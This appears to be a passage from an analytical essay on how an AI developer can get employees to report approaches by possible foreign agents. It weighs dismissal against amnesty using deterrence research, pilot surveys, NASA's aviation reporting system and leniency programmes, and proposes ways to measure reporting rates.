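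Until then Tom had counted on a 5 per cent chance of discovery. Martin can raise it to nearly 100 per cent with an anonymous email. Tom now has to choose between doing what Martin wants, losing $2 million when the email arrives, and going to the security team himself. If coming forward would cost him $60,000, he has little reason to agree to anything that would cost him more. If it would cost him $2 million, Martin can demand far more. In this sense the firm decides how much power a blackmailer has over its late reporters, because it sets what they lose by coming forward.

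Martin also takes a risk, because exposing Tom would end Tom's usefulness and draw attention to Martin. He may be bluffing, but Tom would risk his career by assuming so. If Tom hands over the names, he has more to hide, because he has given confidential information to an outsider and could be sued. If Martin later asks for trade secrets and Tom complies, Tom could be committing a crime. Each time Tom complies, he has more to lose by refusing the next request.

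Under the US government's adjudicative guidelines for security clearances, hidden conduct counts against a person if it leaves them open to pressure from a foreign intelligence service, and steps to remove that vulnerability count in their favour. A married man who has told his wife and his security officer about an affair is much harder to blackmail than one who has told neither. An AI developer that dismisses everyone who confesses late would make it harder for its staff to protect themselves this way.

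### What the calculation leaves out

Few people would calculate p × S before deciding whether to report a dinner. Many would report because they like their employer, believe the model weights need protecting, or are used to filling in the form. The penalty may hardly matter to them. Others would stay silent for reasons largely unrelated to money. Nora may be ashamed of her debts, and someone in love with Martin might be unwilling to give him up, however much money was at stake.

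Tom may also misjudge p, since he can only guess it from office gossip and what he thinks the firm monitors. Fear of a large loss could make him report even when silence has the smaller expected loss, much as people buy insurance that costs more than they expect to claim. Or he may tell himself that Martin is harmless and treat the chance of discovery as zero.

The sums also leave out what an employee might gain from silence. Someone who has already agreed to work for Martin could be receiving money from him and would not report him under any plausible rule. The threat of dismissal matters most for people who have done little or nothing wrong and are deciding whether to report a contact.

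### Certainty and severity in research on crime

In the formula, doubling p has the same effect as doubling S, but research on crime suggests that people respond to the two differently. Becker noted that people with judicial experience commonly believed that changing the chance of conviction affects crime more than changing the punishment. NSI (2024), a security research company, ranks the likelihood of punishment as the most important influence on behaviour, followed by its speed and then its severity. It also says that people's estimates of the risk often affect how much they break rules.

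The criminologist Nagin argues in *Deterrence* that the certainty of apprehension, meaning the chance that the authorities catch someone, deters more effectively than the severity of what follows. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary of his work by the US Justice Department's research agency, calls certainty "a vastly more powerful deterrent than the punishment".

If the same is true of researchers at AI developers, a firm that wants more reports should worry less about the size of the penalty and more about whether staff expect it to notice unreported contacts. A private employer can easily add a line about dismissal to its code of conduct, but making detection more likely is harder. Police can put more officers on a street, whereas an AI developer cannot monitor whom its staff meet outside work.

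The comparison requires caution for two reasons. Most of this research concerns crimes that people commit, whereas non-disclosure is a failure to act. NIJ also says that harsher sentences fail partly because criminals know little about the penalties for particular crimes. An employer can tell all staff exactly what the penalty is, so severity might deter somewhat more at work than it does in criminal law.

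### Sanctions and security rules at work

Research on employees is closer to Nora's situation, but its methods are weaker. *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior* lists 53 publications on deterrence and employee compliance from 2000 to 2022. Most are surveys in which staff describe their own behaviour or say what they would do in a hypothetical situation. They cover topics such as personal internet use and computer security policies. None deals with contact reporting or AI developers.

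Employees who expect punishment are somewhat more likely to say that they follow the rules. Across 35 studies published between 2003 and 2018, with 10,547 responses, the average correlation with compliance was 0.33 for the perceived certainty of formal punishment and 0.29 for its severity. Differences in perceived certainty therefore account for about a tenth of the differences in compliance. The correlation for the speed of punishment was 0.22, but it comes from only four studies.

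Estimates of how strongly punishment affects compliance differ. Cram, Proudfoot and D'Arcy combined 25 studies in *Seeing the forest and the trees* (2017) and found only a weak link between compliance and rewards or punishment. Employees' attitudes, personal norms and beliefs mattered more. Two years later, using a larger set of studies, they found that detection and severity had medium effects, between 0.30 and 0.50. All these figures may be too high, because people who want to look conscientious on a questionnaire might claim both to obey the rules and to expect punishment for breaking them.

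Within the averages, severity correlated with compliance at 0.40 where the misconduct was at least partly malicious, such as unauthorised access, and at 0.24 where it was not. This difference matters for a contact-reporting duty because hiding Martin out of embarrassment is closer to the second kind.

Some individual surveys found that harsh penalties backfired. According to *A summary of prior studies on employee noncompliance behavior*, Herath and Rao found in 2009 that staff were more willing to follow security policies if they thought detection was likely, but less willing if they expected severe punishment. Li and colleagues reported in 2010 that the threat of severe sanctions worked only on employees with very weak personal objections to misusing the internet, and reduced the intention to comply among those with moderate or strong objections.

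One explanation is that people who already want to do the right thing take a heavy threat as an insult. Later surveys partly fit this. Jaeger and colleagues found in 2021 that staff with a positive attitude to a security policy followed their own norms and paid little attention to sanctions, while those who disliked the policy but obeyed it responded mainly to how severe the sanctions were. Liu and colleagues found in 2022 that expecting punishment had more effect on less committed employees. By threatening dismissal, an AI developer might therefore get more reports from staff who regard the duty as a nuisance, at the risk of annoying those who would have reported anyway.

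In Ugrin and Pearson's 2013 survey, the threat of dismissal alone was effective against viewing pornography or managing personal finances at work. To discourage personal email and social networking, employers had to combine the threat with detection and active enforcement. A plausible reading is that people believe the threat when the conduct is obviously out of place at work and discount it when everyone does it. Dinner with someone from a conference is ordinary conduct, so employees may also discount a threat of dismissal for not reporting it.

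### Two studies of what employees did

Field studies, which observe behaviour in real workplaces, offer better evidence than questionnaires. Hensel and Kacprzak used company records to study what happened when an employer punished staff who broke its internet policy. The punishment also affected the behaviour of unpunished colleagues, and the effect was still there when the data ended three months later. The study had no control group, so something else might have caused the change, but it is still some of the best support for the view that people take a rule seriously once they have seen their employer enforce it.

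Jiang, Siponen and colleagues (2023), in *The Impacts of Internet Monitoring on Employees' Cyberloafing and Organizational Citizenship Behavior*, followed employees after an organisation began monitoring their internet use. Monitoring reduced cyberloafing (personal browsing at work), partly because staff worried about sanctions, but it also made them less willing to help beyond their job descriptions. Four months later, the effect on browsing had disappeared, but staff were still doing less for the organisation.

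That result should worry a security team. Internet monitoring can detect browsing whether or not staff co-operate, but a contact-reporting duty depends on goodwill. Nora has to decide that a remark over dinner was odd enough to mention, and a colleague has to decide that it is worth telling someone about Martin. If heavier surveillance made staff slightly more afraid for a few months and less helpful for much longer, the firm could end up with fewer reports. A single study of web browsing is limited evidence, but it measured the side effect that matters most here, which is that staff become less willing to help.

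### Pilots who hide illness

Airline pilots face a choice more like Tom's than browsing the web is. They must pass regular medical examinations, and a pilot who admits to depression or anxiety may lose the certificate they need to fly. Many of their symptoms would turn out to be minor or treatable, much as most contacts an AI researcher reports would turn out to be innocent.

*Mental health of airline pilots in France* (Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues, 2025) analysed an anonymous online survey of 1,220 members of the main French pilots' union, conducted in autumn 2022. Of these, 346 did not want to tell their aviation doctor about psychological symptoms for fear of losing their certificate (28 per cent of the sample and 36 per cent of those who answered the question). In answer to another question, 659 said they would declare symptoms if doing so could not affect their fitness to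 fly (54 per cent of the sample and 78 per cent of those who answered).

About 24 per cent of the pilots who hid symptoms had scores indicating an anxiety disorder, compared with 6 per cent of those who did not. After allowing for fatigue, depression scores and other factors, Percheron and colleagues found that the odds of such a disorder were 2.67 times as high among pilots who hid symptoms (95 per cent confidence interval 1.48 to 4.80). The survey cannot show whether hiding symptoms makes pilots anxious or whether anxious pilots have more to hide. In either case, examiners were less likely to hear about symptoms from the pilots they most needed to know about.

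Many of the pilots who wanted help got it elsewhere. In the previous year, 114 had consulted a psychiatrist or psychologist, but only 21 had gone to an occupational doctor or aviation examiner. Nora might similarly tell a friend or therapist about Martin and never tell the security team.

American surveys have produced higher figures. Hoffman and colleagues surveyed US military pilots online between November 2019 and August 2021. *Self-Reported Health Care Avoidance Behavior in U.S. Military Pilots* reports that 72 per cent of them had avoided medical care for fear of losing their flying status, and 42.5 per cent had withheld information at a screening. *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour* compares 3,765 US pilots with 1,405 Canadian pilots and reports healthcare avoidance among 56 per cent of the US group.

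These percentages are uncertain. Pilots chose whether to take part, and those with a grievance may have been keener to do so. Air & Space Forces Magazine points out that nobody can verify the anonymous answers in the military survey. But a comparison with non-pilots suggests that the effect is real. Among American women who answered another online survey, 84 per cent of 154 pilots had felt some aversion to seeking health care, compared with 28 per cent of 131 non-pilots.

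The delay may do more harm than the original problem. A 2026 review, *Alcohol, Cancer, Neurobiology, and Aviation Safety*, concludes that fear of professional consequences may lead pilots to put off treatment until their condition is more severe. In the worst known case, a Germanwings co-pilot who had been severely depressed for several weeks and had not told the airline deliberately crashed an airliner in 2015, killing everyone on board.

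### What the pilots do and do not show about dismissal

The surveys of pilots do not show that punishing silence makes people hide, although at first they seem to support opponents of severe penalties. These pilots fear the consequences of telling the truth, so their R in the formula is very large.

Punishing silence may not be enough if people also expect reporting to hurt them. An American civilian pilot who lies on the federal medical form can be prosecuted under section 1001, the same law that covers false statements on a clearance questionnaire. Many pilots apparently withhold information anyway, presumably because they think they are unlikely to be caught and that honesty could end their careers. An AI developer that dismisses people for hiding contacts, and also quietly sidelines those who report them, should expect many employees to conceal their contacts.

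The fear should be weaker at an AI developer. A pilot without a medical certificate cannot fly for any airline, while a researcher who loses a job over Martin can work for a rival. Nora therefore has less to lose than a pilot, whether she reports the contact or stays silent. Foreign researchers on work visas are probably closer to the pilot's position.

Culture as well as fear can lead people to conceal problems. *Barriers and Facilitators to Mental Health Support Among Airline Pilots*, a 2025 review, describes a profession that values self-reliance, where colleagues may encourage each other to hide problems. It adds that pilots tend to be overconfident about their own mental health and less confident about their colleagues'. AI researchers could easily make the same mistake about foreign approaches, each thinking that only other people might be taken in.

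### Phishing and not knowing what to report

Many employees say nothing because it does not occur to them that they should. *When technology is not enough* (2025) describes a pilot study of security culture at an industrial company where accidents could be dangerous. Most of the staff interviewed said they would feel safe reporting a security incident. They knew about the email button for reporting phishing, fraudulent messages meant to steal passwords. But most were unsure how to report anything else or what was worth reporting, and most had never reported an incident any other way.

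These were interviews at one company, and people may be braver in an interview than after a real mistake. The finding still shows how a firm could misread a lack of reports. If Nora's colleagues have never realised that an offer of paid work counts as a reportable contact, threatening them with dismissal will not make them report one. The threat might even make things worse if the first person to learn about the rule does so by losing her job.

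Some things are also much easier to report than others. An employee who flags a suspicious email clicks the button once and reveals nothing about herself, but to report Martin, Nora would have to describe two dinners, a divorce and her debts. A firm with excellent figures for phishing reports therefore cannot assume that its staff would also tell it about their friends.

In a 2021 survey by Shahbaznezhad and colleagues, employees who thought their employer could monitor them were less inclined to click on a phishing email. That finding doesn't help much here, because a security team also needs to know whether someone who has already clicked will admit it, preferably within minutes. A fear of punishment that prevents some clicks could also make employees slower to admit the others.

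### Cleared staff

The man with the dating profiles reported his amateur radio contacts but hid the women he had met online, even though the same clearance was at stake in both cases. The most likely reason is that the women were more embarrassing to talk about.

His case suggests that even the threat of losing a clearance does not reliably produce reports when R is high. It cannot show how often the threat works, because published clearance appeals involve people whom the government has already decided to refuse. Someone who reports a friendship and keeps her clearance leaves no public ruling. For every man like him, there could be hundreds who reported promptly because they feared losing their jobs, or hundreds who concealed contacts and have not been caught.

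### How a firm could find out

An AI developer could test the effect of its own rule. Many companies already send their staff fake phishing emails to see who reports them. The developer could hire someone to play Martin, with a script that stops at an offer of paid work. It could then count how many of the employees he approaches tell the security team within five working days.

To compare two rules, the firm could assign teams to them at random. One rule might make dismissal the normal penalty for reporting late, and the other might make it the penalty only for lying. If 40 of 100 employees reported the approach under the first rule and 55 of 100 under the second, chance would be unlikely to explain the gap. The firm should also record whether colleagues who heard about the approach reported it, which would give a rough estimate of p.

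Staff may trust their employer less, and so report fewer contacts, if they discover that it sent someone to dinner posing as a friend. The firm would have to promise not to discipline anyone who failed the test, and keep the approach short and free of any romantic element. A large developer might need months to collect enough cases, and a small one might never get enough.

A less intrusive method is to ask employees anonymously whether they have had a contact that the rule covers and, if so, whether they reported it. The firm would learn very little from counting reports alone, because if reports double after it introduces a stricter penalty, staff may have become more honest, or foreign intelligence services may have become more interested in them.

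## Rules that make reporting the safer choice

An AI developer has little control over whether it catches Nora if she hides her contact with Martin, but it can decide what happens to her if she reports it. It can therefore make reporting safer quickly and at little expense, while reserving dismissal for people who lie.

### What to promise

The firm could add a promise like this to its contact-reporting duty.

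> We will not dismiss you, demote you or cut your pay for telling us about a contact. If you report late, we will not punish the delay, as long as your report reaches us before we learn of the contact from someone else. The same applies if you correct a false answer on a past certification. You can use this protection for late reports and corrections once in three years. We may limit your access, on full pay, while we look into a report. We may still act on other things you did, such as taking money, sharing confidential information or lying to us during the inquiry.

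If Nora came forward in February, a month after ticking "no" on the form, she would keep her job. The firm could pause her access to the weights and tell her to refuse the $5,000. If she had already sent Martin a training plan, the firm could still dismiss her for that.

A written promise would probably bind the firm under *Guz*, as company lawyers will argue. But Nora has little reason to trust a promise that the firm can break, and without one the law would barely protect her.

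The objection that an honest report may reveal a real danger is harder to answer. Suppose Nora says she is in love with Martin and will go on seeing him. The firm can't leave her with access to the weights, but it can give her other work at the same pay and set a date to review the decision. A small firm may have no other work to offer, so it could promise several months' severance pay instead of a guaranteed job. Nora would still lose something by reporting, but much less than if the firm caught her hiding the relationship.

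### A late-report amnesty with a cut-off

A late-report amnesty lets people who have missed the deadline still come forward, but it could also tempt them to wait. Suppose Tom could use the amnesty until investigators questioned him. If he expected some warning four times out of five, he could stay silent and confess only when warned. The chance that the firm would catch him before he confessed would fall from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, and his expected loss from being caught from $100,000 to $20,000.

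The sample promise avoids this by ending the amnesty when the firm learns of the contact. Tom cannot tell when that happens, so he risks losing the amnesty every day he waits. The drawback is that someone who suspects the firm already knows has less reason to come forward. The firm could offer that person a lighter penalty, though not a full amnesty. It should also log when it first hears of each contact, so that nobody can later claim falsely that it already knew.

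If the firm also sets a deadline for declaring old contacts when it introduces the duty, it should do so only once, or staff will wait for the next opportunity.

### What pilots get for reporting mistakes

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain after its crew misunderstood an air traffic clearance, killing everyone on board. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, but that airline had warned only its own pilots, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026).

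The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, wanted to hear about near misses. It concluded that people would report more freely to an agency that could not punish them, so NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since April 1976. Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), a pilot who reports her own violation can still receive a formal finding against her, but the FAA will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets certain conditions.

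- She broke the rule inadvertently.
- The violation involved no crime or accident and did not show that she was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found her in violation during the previous five years.
- She sent the report within ten days of the violation, or of when she knew or should have known about it.

NASA removes names before it shares what it has learned, and the FAA says nobody has breached that confidentiality. But NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached.

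NASA generally receives more than 10,000 reports a month. In February 2026 it received 8,846, of which airline and air-taxi pilots sent 4,695. Yet many pilots hide illness from their aviation doctors. The contrast suggests that people will admit embarrassing things when reporting protects them. The evidence is weak, because flying at the wrong altitude is easier to admit than depression, and some pilots may file only to avoid a penalty.

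The ten-day limit applies whether or not the FAA already knows about the violation. This makes it easy to prove that a report was on time, but a pilot who reports on the eleventh day gets no protection. An AI developer could use both rules, with a fixed deadline for ordinary reports and the amnesty for later ones. It cannot copy the anonymity, because its security team needs to know that Martin has approached Nora, while NASA can warn other pilots about a confusing clearance without naming anyone.

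### Railways and the "known event"

In a similar scheme for American railways, private employers give up some of their power to punish. Staff who report unsafe events to NASA are exempt from both federal enforcement and discipline by their employer. The regulator, the railway and labour representatives set the conditions for this exemption in an agreement for each site. *Better Communication of Safety Information Could Improve the Close Call System* (2022), from Congress's audit office, the GAO, found that only 23 of nearly 800 railways were taking part that August.

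The big freight railways held out because they feared that a worker who broke a safety rule, and realised that the railway already knew, might report it to escape discipline. They called such cases "known events". Fortune's *Railroad giants slam the brakes on safety hotline* (2023) describes this objection and the unions' reply that staff were reluctant to use the railways' own hotlines. In FreightWaves' *Rail trade group says federal safety hotline could be misused*, the railways' main worry is workers who repeatedly report known events to escape discipline. Norfolk Southern agreed to join in January 2024, almost a year after one of its trains derailed in East Palestine, Ohio, according to Fortune (2024). The Federal Railroad Administration has since finalised a rule on the scheme, which it wants to extend nationwide.

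The sample promise follows the railways' position on late reports, so Nora gets no amnesty if she reports late and the firm already knows about the contact. But if she reports within the five-day deadline, she should be protected even if a colleague has already named Martin, because she has followed the rule and could not have known about the colleague's report.

### Leniency for companies that report themselves

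When companies secretly agree to fix prices, American prosecutors give leniency to the first one that reports the scheme and cooperates. From 1993 until April 2022, a company seeking leniency had to end its illegal conduct promptly after discovering it but did not have to report it immediately, according to JD Supra. The Justice Department's *Antitrust Division Updates Its Leniency Policy* added a requirement to report promptly. Jonathan Kanter, who then ran the division, said that a company that "sits on its hands hoping it goes unnoticed" did not deserve leniency.

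For other corporate crimes, the department adopted a common policy in March 2026. A company must report promptly and before the department learns of the misconduct on its own, according to Cooley's *DOJ Announces New Corporate Enforcement and Voluntary Self-Disclosure Policy* (2026).

The EPA, the federal environmental regulator, waives the part of a penalty that reflects a violation's severity if the company discloses the violation within 21 days of discovering it and before a regulator would probably have found it, and meets seven other conditions. The agency can still take any money the company saved by breaking the law. Violations that caused serious harm do not qualify, nor do those that repeat a similar violation at the same site within three years.

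Two details of the environmental policy would suit a contact-reporting duty. A company can disclose that it "may have" broken the law without admitting that it did, which would help an employee who isn't sure whether an offer counts. A company that misses the deadline automatically receives a letter saying it is ineligible, but FedCenter notes that the letter is not a final decision on whether a late disclosure deserves some credit.

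Miller's *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (2009) analysed 20 years of American cartel prosecutions and found results consistent with leniency improving both detection and deterrence. But leniency may work less well if authorities stop looking for cartels themselves. The OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023) reports that leniency applications in its member jurisdictions fell by 58 per cent between 2015 and 2021. The OECD says one possible reason is that authorities relied on confessions and moved resources away from detection, so companies had less reason to confess. Applications rose again until 2023. An AI developer that offers an amnesty should likewise keep looking for hidden contacts.

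A contact-reporting rule should not copy the race among cartel members to confess first. They hurry because each fears that another will report them. If Martin has approached two employees, Nora and Tom, the firm wants to hear from both.

### The amnesty for undisclosed research funding

In January 2021 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the Justice Department was considering an amnesty for academics who disclosed past foreign funding. According to Inside Higher Ed, the department was then prosecuting more than a dozen academics, most of them ethnic Chinese, for allegedly hiding such funding. The prosecutions were part of its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage.

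The biochemists' society ASBMB (2021) supported an amnesty, arguing that it would let scientists correct honest mistakes and help remove bad actors. Eight Republican senators opposed it that May in a letter published by the Office of Senator Rubio (2021). They worried about how it would affect pending cases and what signal it would send to researchers tempted to hide foreign ties in future, and they complained that the department had not consulted Congress. The senators said the plan rewarded people who had broken the law to steal research, but the reported proposal was about declaring money.

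Some officials were still discussing an amnesty in October 2021, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). The Justice Department ended the China Initiative in February 2022 without announcing one. It acknowledged concerns that the initiative had "fueled a narrative of intolerance and bias" (FABBS, *Justice Department Updates Research Security Policy*, 2022). The department would now seek civil penalties from researchers who failed to disclose foreign funding, according to the Heritage Foundation (2022).

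An AI developer could avoid part of this dispute by announcing the amnesty at the same time as the reporting duty. If it fired Tom in July and offered everyone else an amnesty in September, he would reasonably ask why he had been treated differently. The firm should also make clear that the amnesty covers late reporting but not theft.

### Who receives the report, and how soon they reply

Nora's manager influences her bonus and promotion, and she may not want him to know about her debts. The firm should let her report to a small team that has no say in pay or discipline. Similarly, NASA handles the aviation and railway reports because staff might not trust their employer or a regulator to keep their names confidential.

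A team with no power to punish might keep something serious to itself, so the firm can require it to pass on evidence of crimes or leaked secrets, and tell staff about this rule in advance. Otherwise the team should tell Nora's manager only what he needs to know, such as that she will be working on another project for a month. The team can't promise to keep her report from a court that orders the firm to produce it.

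Nora needs a quick reply because Martin is waiting for her answer. NASA returns a time-stamped slip to each pilot as proof of the report. An AI developer could send Nora a receipt the same day and advice within three working days. If security staff cannot assess Martin that quickly, they can at least tell her not to answer him yet and when they will call.

They should also tell her how the matter ended. *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, a study by the US health department's Office of Inspector General, found that hospitals investigated few of the harmful events they recorded and made improvements after even fewer. Employees who see nothing come of their reports may not bother next time.

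Staff also need to hear about reports that ended well. NASA publishes a monthly newsletter of anonymised reports. A firm could circulate a few disguised cases each quarter and say how many of the people who reported contacts kept their jobs and access.

### When to dismiss

The firm should reserve dismissal mainly for employees who lie to investigators, leave a false certification uncorrected or repeatedly conceal contacts. A first failure to report would bring one of the lighter penalties on the graded scale.

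Some security staff will object that one concealed contact can do enormous damage. If Nora has taken money or passed on secrets, the firm can dismiss her for that. If it is only unsure whether to trust her, it can remove her access to the weights without firing her.

It also has to define "repeatedly", and could use three years, as the environmental regulator does, or five, as the FAA does. It should count hidden contacts, not reports. If Nora promptly reports six approaches in a year, she may simply be working on something that interests many outsiders. If the firm treats those reports as a warning sign, her colleagues will learn to stop reporting after their first contact.

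### Positive incentives

Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University argue that employers should also give staff reasons to be loyal. In *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats*, Moore, Perl and colleagues (2016) studied whether employees believe that their organisation values them, cares about their well-being and treats them fairly. They first examined three cases in which disgruntled insiders had deliberately caused harm, and judged this sense of support to be poor in all three.

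They then surveyed people familiar with insider-threat cases, one from each organisation, and received 23 usable responses. Respondents who thought that staff felt better supported also reported less computer-related theft and sabotage. Each extra point on the support scale went with about one point less misbehaviour (slope −1.04, 95 per cent confidence interval −2.71 to −0.41). The link with fair treatment was weaker, at −0.35.

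This evidence is thin because the respondents were estimating how their colleagues felt, and only 22 per cent of them answered every question. Moore and colleagues warn that the results may not apply to other organisations and do not establish causation. They also did not measure whether anyone reported outside contacts.

*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, a later article on the same approach, treats supportive management as an addition to rules and monitoring. It suggests combining penalties with confidential grievance procedures, and having investigators look for evidence of an employee's innocence as well as guilt.

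Nora would probably benefit most from help with her debts, which make Martin's $5,000 tempting. If the firm offered confidential financial advice or a cheap loan, she would have a reason to mention them. DCSA similarly reassures cleared staff that mental health treatment is not in itself a reason to lose a clearance, and that seeking help may count in their favour. Paying people for each report would be less sensible, because they would soon report every stranger who messaged them.

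### Measuring the reporting rate

NASA described record numbers of aviation reports in 2023 as a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. NASA may be right, but the numbers would also rise if pilots made more mistakes. Similarly, a low total at an AI developer could mean that employees had few contacts to report or that they didn't report them.

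The firm needs a second source of information to measure how often staff report approaches. Suppose that in one year it learns of 40 reportable approaches from colleagues of the people approached, the FBI or its own investigations, and its records show that the people approached had already reported 14 of them. The observed reporting rate is 14 ÷ 40, or 35 per cent.

The firm can use this rate to estimate the total number of approaches from the number of reports. If it received 60 reports that year and the 40 known approaches were typical, there were about 171 approaches in all (60 ÷ 0.35). Suppose reports fall to 45 the following year. If staff again reported 14 of 40 known approaches, the estimated total would be about 129, and outsiders would probably have made fewer approaches. If staff reported only 8 of the 40, the rate would be 20 per cent and the estimated total 225, meaning that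 approaches had increased and staff had hidden more of them.

The US health department's inspector general measured hospitals in much the same way. Its investigators examined the care of 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018 and found that 299 had suffered harm. They later asked hospitals about 266 of the events. The hospitals' own systems had missed 49 per cent of these, and it was unclear whether they had recorded another 16 per cent, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). In 2012 the share missed was 86 per cent, according to TechTarget.

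Several things could bias the firm's 35 per cent.

- Clumsy approaches are easier for the firm to discover and less embarrassing for staff to report. If they make up most of the 40, the true rate is lower than 35 per cent.
- If many of the 40 came from investigations into suspected leaks, they probably include an unusual number of people with something to hide. The true rate would then be higher.
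- An approach that the firm knows about only because the target reported it does not belong among the 40. But if Nora's report leads the firm to discover that Martin also approached Tom, Tom's case does belong.
- A report that Tom makes after investigators call him should not count among the 14.

Even if the 40 were a random sample, chance would leave a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 22 to 50 per cent. The interval would be wider if Martin were responsible for ten of the approaches, because those cases would resemble one another.

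The firm should also ask the other 26 people why they did not report. The HHS Office of Inspector General found that hospital staff often missed events because they did not regard them as harm. Many of the 26 may likewise not have realised that the rule covered their contact.

### Tracking the rate after a dismissal or an amnesty

The firm should group contacts by when they happened, not by when staff reported them. An amnesty brings in reports of old contacts, which could otherwise look like a sudden improvement in how staff handle new ones.

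It can then compare the reporting rate in the year before the change with the rate in the year after. With 40 known approaches in each year, the number reported would have to rise from 14 to about 23 before chance became an unlikely explanation. Quarterly figures would be almost useless because each would cover only about 10 approaches.

The average delay between a contact and its report gives an earlier indication, because the firm can calculate it from the reports it receives. If staff take longer to report new contacts after an amnesty begins, they may be using the amnesty to wait. After a dismissal, the firm should monitor reports from the dismissed person's team. If those reports stop while other teams continue reporting, the team's members may be afraid to report.

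When reports to one channel fall, the number made to another can help explain why. When reports to an Air Charter Safety Foundation programme declined in 2025, the foundation considered seasonal effects, safer flying and lower participation. AIN (2025) suggested that lower participation could be the more likely explanation, because NASA was still receiving an average of 11,000 reports a month.

### Signs that the programme is failing

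- Staff report strangers' messages on professional networking sites but never a friendship, a romance or an offer of money. They are probably reporting only what costs them nothing.
- Several people remember Martin the day after investigators question a colleague. They may have been waiting to see whether the firm would find out.
- Junior employees lose their jobs for lies that earn senior researchers a warning. The firm should compare penalties by rank, and also by nationality and ethnic origin.
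- People who report contacts leave the firm sooner than their colleagues do. Even if they all resigned voluntarily, others may conclude that reporting ended their careers.
- Nobody uses the amnesty, although an anonymous survey shows that some staff have old contacts they never reported. They either haven't heard of the promise or don't believe it.
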